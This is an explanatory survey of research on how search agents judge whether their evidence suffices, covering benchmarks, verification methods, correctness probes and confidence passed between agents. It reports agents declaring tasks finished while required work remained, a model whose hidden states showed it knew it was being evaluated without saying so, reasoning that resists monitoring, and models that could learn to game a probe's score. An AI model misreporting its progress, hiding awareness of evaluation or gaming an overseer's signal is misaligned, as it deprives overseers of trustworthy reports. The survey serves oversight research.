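Suppose a research agent has to say which of two films came out first and has found a page about each. It answers if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise searches again. The scores below are invented, and the agent's confidence is its correctness score.

| What has happened | Sufficiency | Correctness | What the agent does | Better response |
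|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page gives no release date, so the agent guesses | 0.1 | 0.5 | Searches | Fetch the missing date |
| Both pages give dates, but the agent has mixed them up | 0.9 | 0.5 | Searches | Compare the dates again |
| One page gives no release date, but the agent remembers it | 0.1 | 0.9 | Answers | Fetch a source for the date |

When the agent has mixed up the dates, another search is the wrong remedy, because it takes time and may turn up a remake with a different date. Moving the threshold does not help either, because confidence is 0.5 both when the dates are mixed up and when one is missing. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a single confidence score can show that an output is risky, but often not why or which remedy would help.

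Without looking inside the model, an overseer can sometimes tell that an answer came from memory. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), which creates practice tasks for search agents, records when the right answer first appears in the agent's own text and when it first appears in a retrieved document. If it appears in the agent's text first, the agent probably remembered or guessed it. This measure requires knowing the right answer, but an overseer could make the same comparison for whatever answer the agent proposes.

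### Agents that stop too early or too late

SeekBench, a test of search agents, measures how well they time their answers. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it to compare a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with four agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A language model labelled the evidence in 28,493 runs, and evidence counted as good if it was both clear and sufficient.

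| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without extra training | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| The same model with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| The four trained agents together | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Search-R1, the most cautious trained agent | 22.6% | 18.7% |

An appendix reports that the trained agents answered prematurely in 76.5% of trajectories, and Shao and colleagues do not reconcile this with the 35.3%. The two figures could both be right if the higher one covers only the runs that never found good evidence, which would then be about 46% of the total. Making an agent more cautious in general may also have a drawback, since Search-R1 answered prematurely least often but failed most often to use good evidence.

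The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without any. Evidence clearly helps, but more than two thirds of the answers given with good evidence were still wrong, and more searching would not fix mistakes in using that evidence. The labels may exaggerate this problem, because the labelling model judged each search result against the query that produced it, not the original question. A result that settled one step of a longer question could count as good evidence even if the agent lacked evidence for the other steps.

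*Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026) reports the opposite problem in SLEUTH, an agent that keeps notes of confirmed facts, possible answers and open questions. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, SLEUTH had 20 turns to answer each of 405 MuSiQue questions that required four linked facts. It ran out of turns on 24.7% of them, and in 92% of those runs the right answer had already appeared in its history. Liu concludes that the agent found the answer but failed to commit to it.

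The 92% overstates how often SLEUTH had enough to answer, because an agent can come across the words of an answer before working out that they are the answer. Each question came with only 20 paragraphs, so an agent that kept searching was likely to find the right one. Liu also tested a trigger that prompted SLEUTH to answer from its notes at turn 14 if it had confirmed at least two facts. The share of runs that timed out fell to 11.1%, and correct answers rose from 49.1% to 53.1%. SLEUTH therefore answered about 14 more of every 100 questions but got only 4 more right. If the trigger didn't change its other answers, only about 30% of the extra answers were right. The same trigger barely helped an agent without structured notes, whose score rose from 42.0% to 42.2%.

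A long search can also mean that the agent cannot find the evidence. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, and 48 to 64% of the wrong-answer runs never retrieved a document containing the answer. If an overseer told an agent in this position to answer, the agent would only be guessing. The overseer should change the search or stop it instead, and a sufficiency signal could help it tell these runs from ones that already have the evidence.

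Newer agents still misjudge when they are done. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long tasks carried out on behalf of patients, and 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Only 219 runs reached the limit on actions. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to update software documentation. In 33.1% of the 1,267 submissions examined, the agent missed decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead. When no update was needed, the agents correctly left the documentation alone 28.6 to 85.7% of the time. These failures are a reason to want a sufficiency signal in frontier models, but they are evidence about behaviour and don't show whether those models have such a signal.

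### Checking the evidence from outside

A system can judge sufficiency without reading hidden states by comparing the retrieved evidence with a list of what the question requires. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, add such a check to an existing search agent:

1. A language model reads the question and lists the claims that the evidence must support.
2. After each search, a small verifier model compares the new sentences with each claim and labels the claim matched, partly matched or unmatched.
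3. The agent stops searching once every claim has a match.

Roh and Han first used lists of claims taken from the benchmarks' annotations. On three sets of multi-step questions, HALT cut a 3-billion-parameter agent's searches by 20 to 45%, while the share of exactly correct answers changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. On HotpotQA that share fell from 30.6% to 29.7%, and they could not rule out a true loss of more than 2 points. When a model wrote the claims from the question alone, as it would have to in ordinary use, the savings were smaller, but accuracy held up on all three sets.

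The check can also catch an agent that stops too soon. On 51% of HotpotQA questions, a 7-billion-parameter agent stopped searching before every claim had a match. Roh and Han made it continue on those questions until HALT was satisfied or the search budget ran out, and its accuracy on them rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Accuracy was still low partly because only 57% of the extended searches found a match for every claim.

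HALT's verifier is a trained model and can make mistakes about individual claims. Certify, the method in Zhang and Sun's *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026), also uses language models to list the requirements and match passages to them, but it makes the final decision by logic. For the question about the two films, it would use the rule

release date of film A *and* release date of film B → which film came first.

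The *Horn closure* of a set of facts is everything that follows from them through rules of this form. The computation starts with the facts stated in the passages, adds the conclusion of any rule whose conditions are all in the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The evidence is sufficient if the closure contains an answer to the question. If the passages give only one date, the rule never applies, so Certify reports the other date as missing and can search for it. If they give both, it returns the answer and a certificate, which is a set of passages that would no longer yield the answer if any one were removed.

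The "and" in the rule matters because a record that only links each date to the answer doesn't show whether both dates are needed or just one. A model that judges the evidence as a whole can also accept incomplete evidence when the pages name both films and contain most of the facts.

Answers based on Certify's certificates were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for answers based on all the retrieved passages. Zhang and Sun also made questions unanswerable by deleting a necessary fact from the document collection. When the deletion could be traced to one requirement, Certify identified the deleted fact 87.6% of the time. The logic is reliable only if the system has listed the right requirements, retrieved the right passages and linked them correctly. A common mistake is to take a value from a page about someone or something with a similar name. In a search over 21 million Wikipedia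 passages, checking for this mistake improved decisions about whether to answer by 4 to 13 percentage points.

Unlike probes, outside checks work on models whose hidden states the overseer cannot read. They can also identify the missing fact, while a probe gives only a single score. But they need an explicit list of requirements, which is easy to write for a question about two release dates and much harder for a medical diagnosis. They can also reject good evidence that arrives in an unexpected form. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an automatic check on tool-using agents rejected all 50 test cases with outdated evidence or evidence about the wrong entity. It also rejected four valid runs that had established the required facts in another way, until the researchers repaired it.

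A probe needs no list of requirements and adds almost no computation, but it needs labelled training examples and, as the video experiments showed, a new threshold for new material. Roh and Han did not compare HALT with a rule that reads hidden states, so we can't tell from their results which works better. An overseer with access to both could run a probe at every step and run the slower outside check only before the agent answers or takes an action that is hard to undo.

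### Complete evidence that is wrong

No sufficiency signal can show that an answer is true, because sufficient evidence can contain mistakes. HALT and Certify can both rate a web page as sufficient when it gives the wrong release date. In a long task, the false information may be the agent's own earlier mistake.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models register such mistakes. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number off by one or ten times too large. They then trained probes on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to distinguish contexts with a wrong result from clean ones. They tested one of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

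The probes did this almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997, while measures of uncertainty in the models' output reached at most 0.694. The models' stated confidence didn't help, because they mostly chose one end of the scale or the other and were wrong about equally often at both. Without extended reasoning, they never expressed doubt in their ordinary replies.

The probes may be picking out results that look unusual next to the other numbers in the problem, which is easier than checking the arithmetic. The score rose by 0.38 to 0.41 after a single layer, which is very early for a model to have redone a calculation. Goel and colleagues tested for this by leaving one type of error out of training, and the probes still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91. The probes are therefore unlikely to have memorised the marks of each error, but different errors can produce odd-looking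 numbers in similar ways.

The probes that detected wrong steps also did not predict whether a wrong step would spoil the final answer. They scored 0.47 to 0.53, which is no better than guessing. These figures are imprecise because few wrong steps turned a right answer into a wrong one. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems, and their accuracy fell by just 4 to 8 points when a step was wrong.

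Goel and colleagues then used the probe to trigger repairs. Regenerating the previous step broke almost as many answers as it fixed. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one that the probe scored as least like an error worked better. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed four answers and broke none. The best repair also seemed to depend on the type of error, since regenerating the step helped when the units were wrong but did harm when the model had used the wrong percentage. However, there were only 9 to 16 examples of each type, so an overseer could not yet base a policy on this.

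### Information a system contains, uses and can report

A probe can find a problem that the model does not mention because a model may contain information that is not available when it assesses itself. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes information that a system contains, information that it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and information that is available when it assesses itself. Experiments in this field test the three separately.

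| The information is | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | Train a probe | Probes for wrong arithmetic steps |
| Used | Change the hidden states and see whether behaviour changes | Edits that made video models answer |
| Available for self-assessment | Ask the model | Stated confidence |

Goel and colleagues' result belongs in the first row. They found the information in the models' hidden states but did not establish that the models used it, and the models' stated confidence did not reflect it.

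Agolli argues that requiring an AI agent to give up conclusions that its own self-assessment rejects can make the agent worse, even if its self-assessments are usually right. An agent that kept such a conclusion would be in a state philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it.

Agolli's example has 1,000 conclusions that a reliable evaluator has already challenged. The agent has an internal signal of sound reasoning that its self-assessment cannot access, and it keeps the 140 conclusions for which this signal is present. The self-assessment rejects 101 of those 140. Letting it veto them would discard 57 well-founded conclusions to remove 44 bad ones. The self-assessment is therefore right in only 44% of the cases where its veto would change anything, even though it is right about 92% of all 1,000 conclusions.

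Agolli recommends checking a conclusion when the self-assessment is negative, rather than dropping it. Suppose each check carries a penalty of 0.2 and reporting a bad conclusion carries a penalty of 1. Checking is then worthwhile for the disputed conclusions, 44% of which are bad, but not for the 39 that both the signal and the self-assessment favour, only one of which is bad.

The numbers are invented, and Agolli notes that no study has yet measured an internal signal of sound reasoning, as opposed to correct answers. But the point about disputed cases also applies to probes. An overseer who plans to use a correctness probe to overrule a model needs to know how often the probe is right when the two disagree. An AUROC for the whole test set does not measure this.

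### Uncertainty lost between agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, and uncertainty can be lost when one agent passes its result to the next. Suppose one agent looks up a film's release date, finds two films with the same title and picks one almost at random. It passes on only "1962", so the agent that compares the dates can't tell that the choice was nearly a tie. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*, because an uncertain decision becomes a reliable-looking input that later agents trust too much.

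The loss grows with the length of the chain. If five agents each have an independent 90% chance of being right, and the result depends on all of them, it is right 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. The last agent may still report 90% confidence, because it can assess only its own step.

Shi and colleagues mainly argue for a change in design, but in small experiments they also found that giving the next agent a signal of the first agent's uncertainty made it less overconfident in every model they tested. They propose attaching information from the first agent's hidden states to its output, either as a few extra vectors or as part of the states themselves. This could preserve the reasons for doubt that a single score loses, but it is hard for people to inspect, and the receiving model has to be able to use another model's internal vectors.

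More simply, an agent could pass on the date with a sufficiency score and a correctness score. The next agent would find out which film the question refers to if sufficiency were low, and reread the page if correctness were low. Two numbers carry much less information than a hidden state, but a person can read them and agents built on different models can exchange them.

### Access, frontier models and training

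Using a probe requires access to the model's hidden states. The developer of a commercial model has this access, but customers and outside auditors usually don't, so they would have to rely on outside checks, the model's own statements, or scores the developer supplies.

We also know little about how well sufficiency and correctness probes work in the frontier models of late 2026. In some earlier experiments, the advantage of probes over asking the model or reading its output probabilities shrank as models grew, so probes might be less necessary for larger models. But the case for reading hidden states would be stronger if large models did more of their thinking without writing it down, and there are signs that they do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without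 written reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Their use is evidence that a developer can read hidden states at production scale. It is not evidence that sufficiency probes would work at that scale, because the monitors are mainly used to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words.

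One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model turns a hidden state into a text description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's hidden states indicated that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Such a description might one day identify a missing piece of evidence, which a probe's score cannot do. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so an overseer would need to confirm them by other means, as the researchers did in their case studies.

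Training a model on a probe's score could make the score useless. A model rewarded for a high score can learn to move its hidden states along the probe's direction. If later processing doesn't use that direction, the score for sufficient evidence or correctness will rise while the answers stay the same. Agolli raises a related problem with rewarding an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. The agent might reason better, or it might learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps.

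These are arguments about what could happen, not experimental results, and they apply to some kinds of training more than others. Li and colleagues' SuffiCE was trained on a target that came from a fixed model's answers, so it could not raise that target by changing its own hidden states. A developer who did train on a probe's score could later use held-out labelled examples to test whether a high score still meant that the evidence was there or the answer was right.
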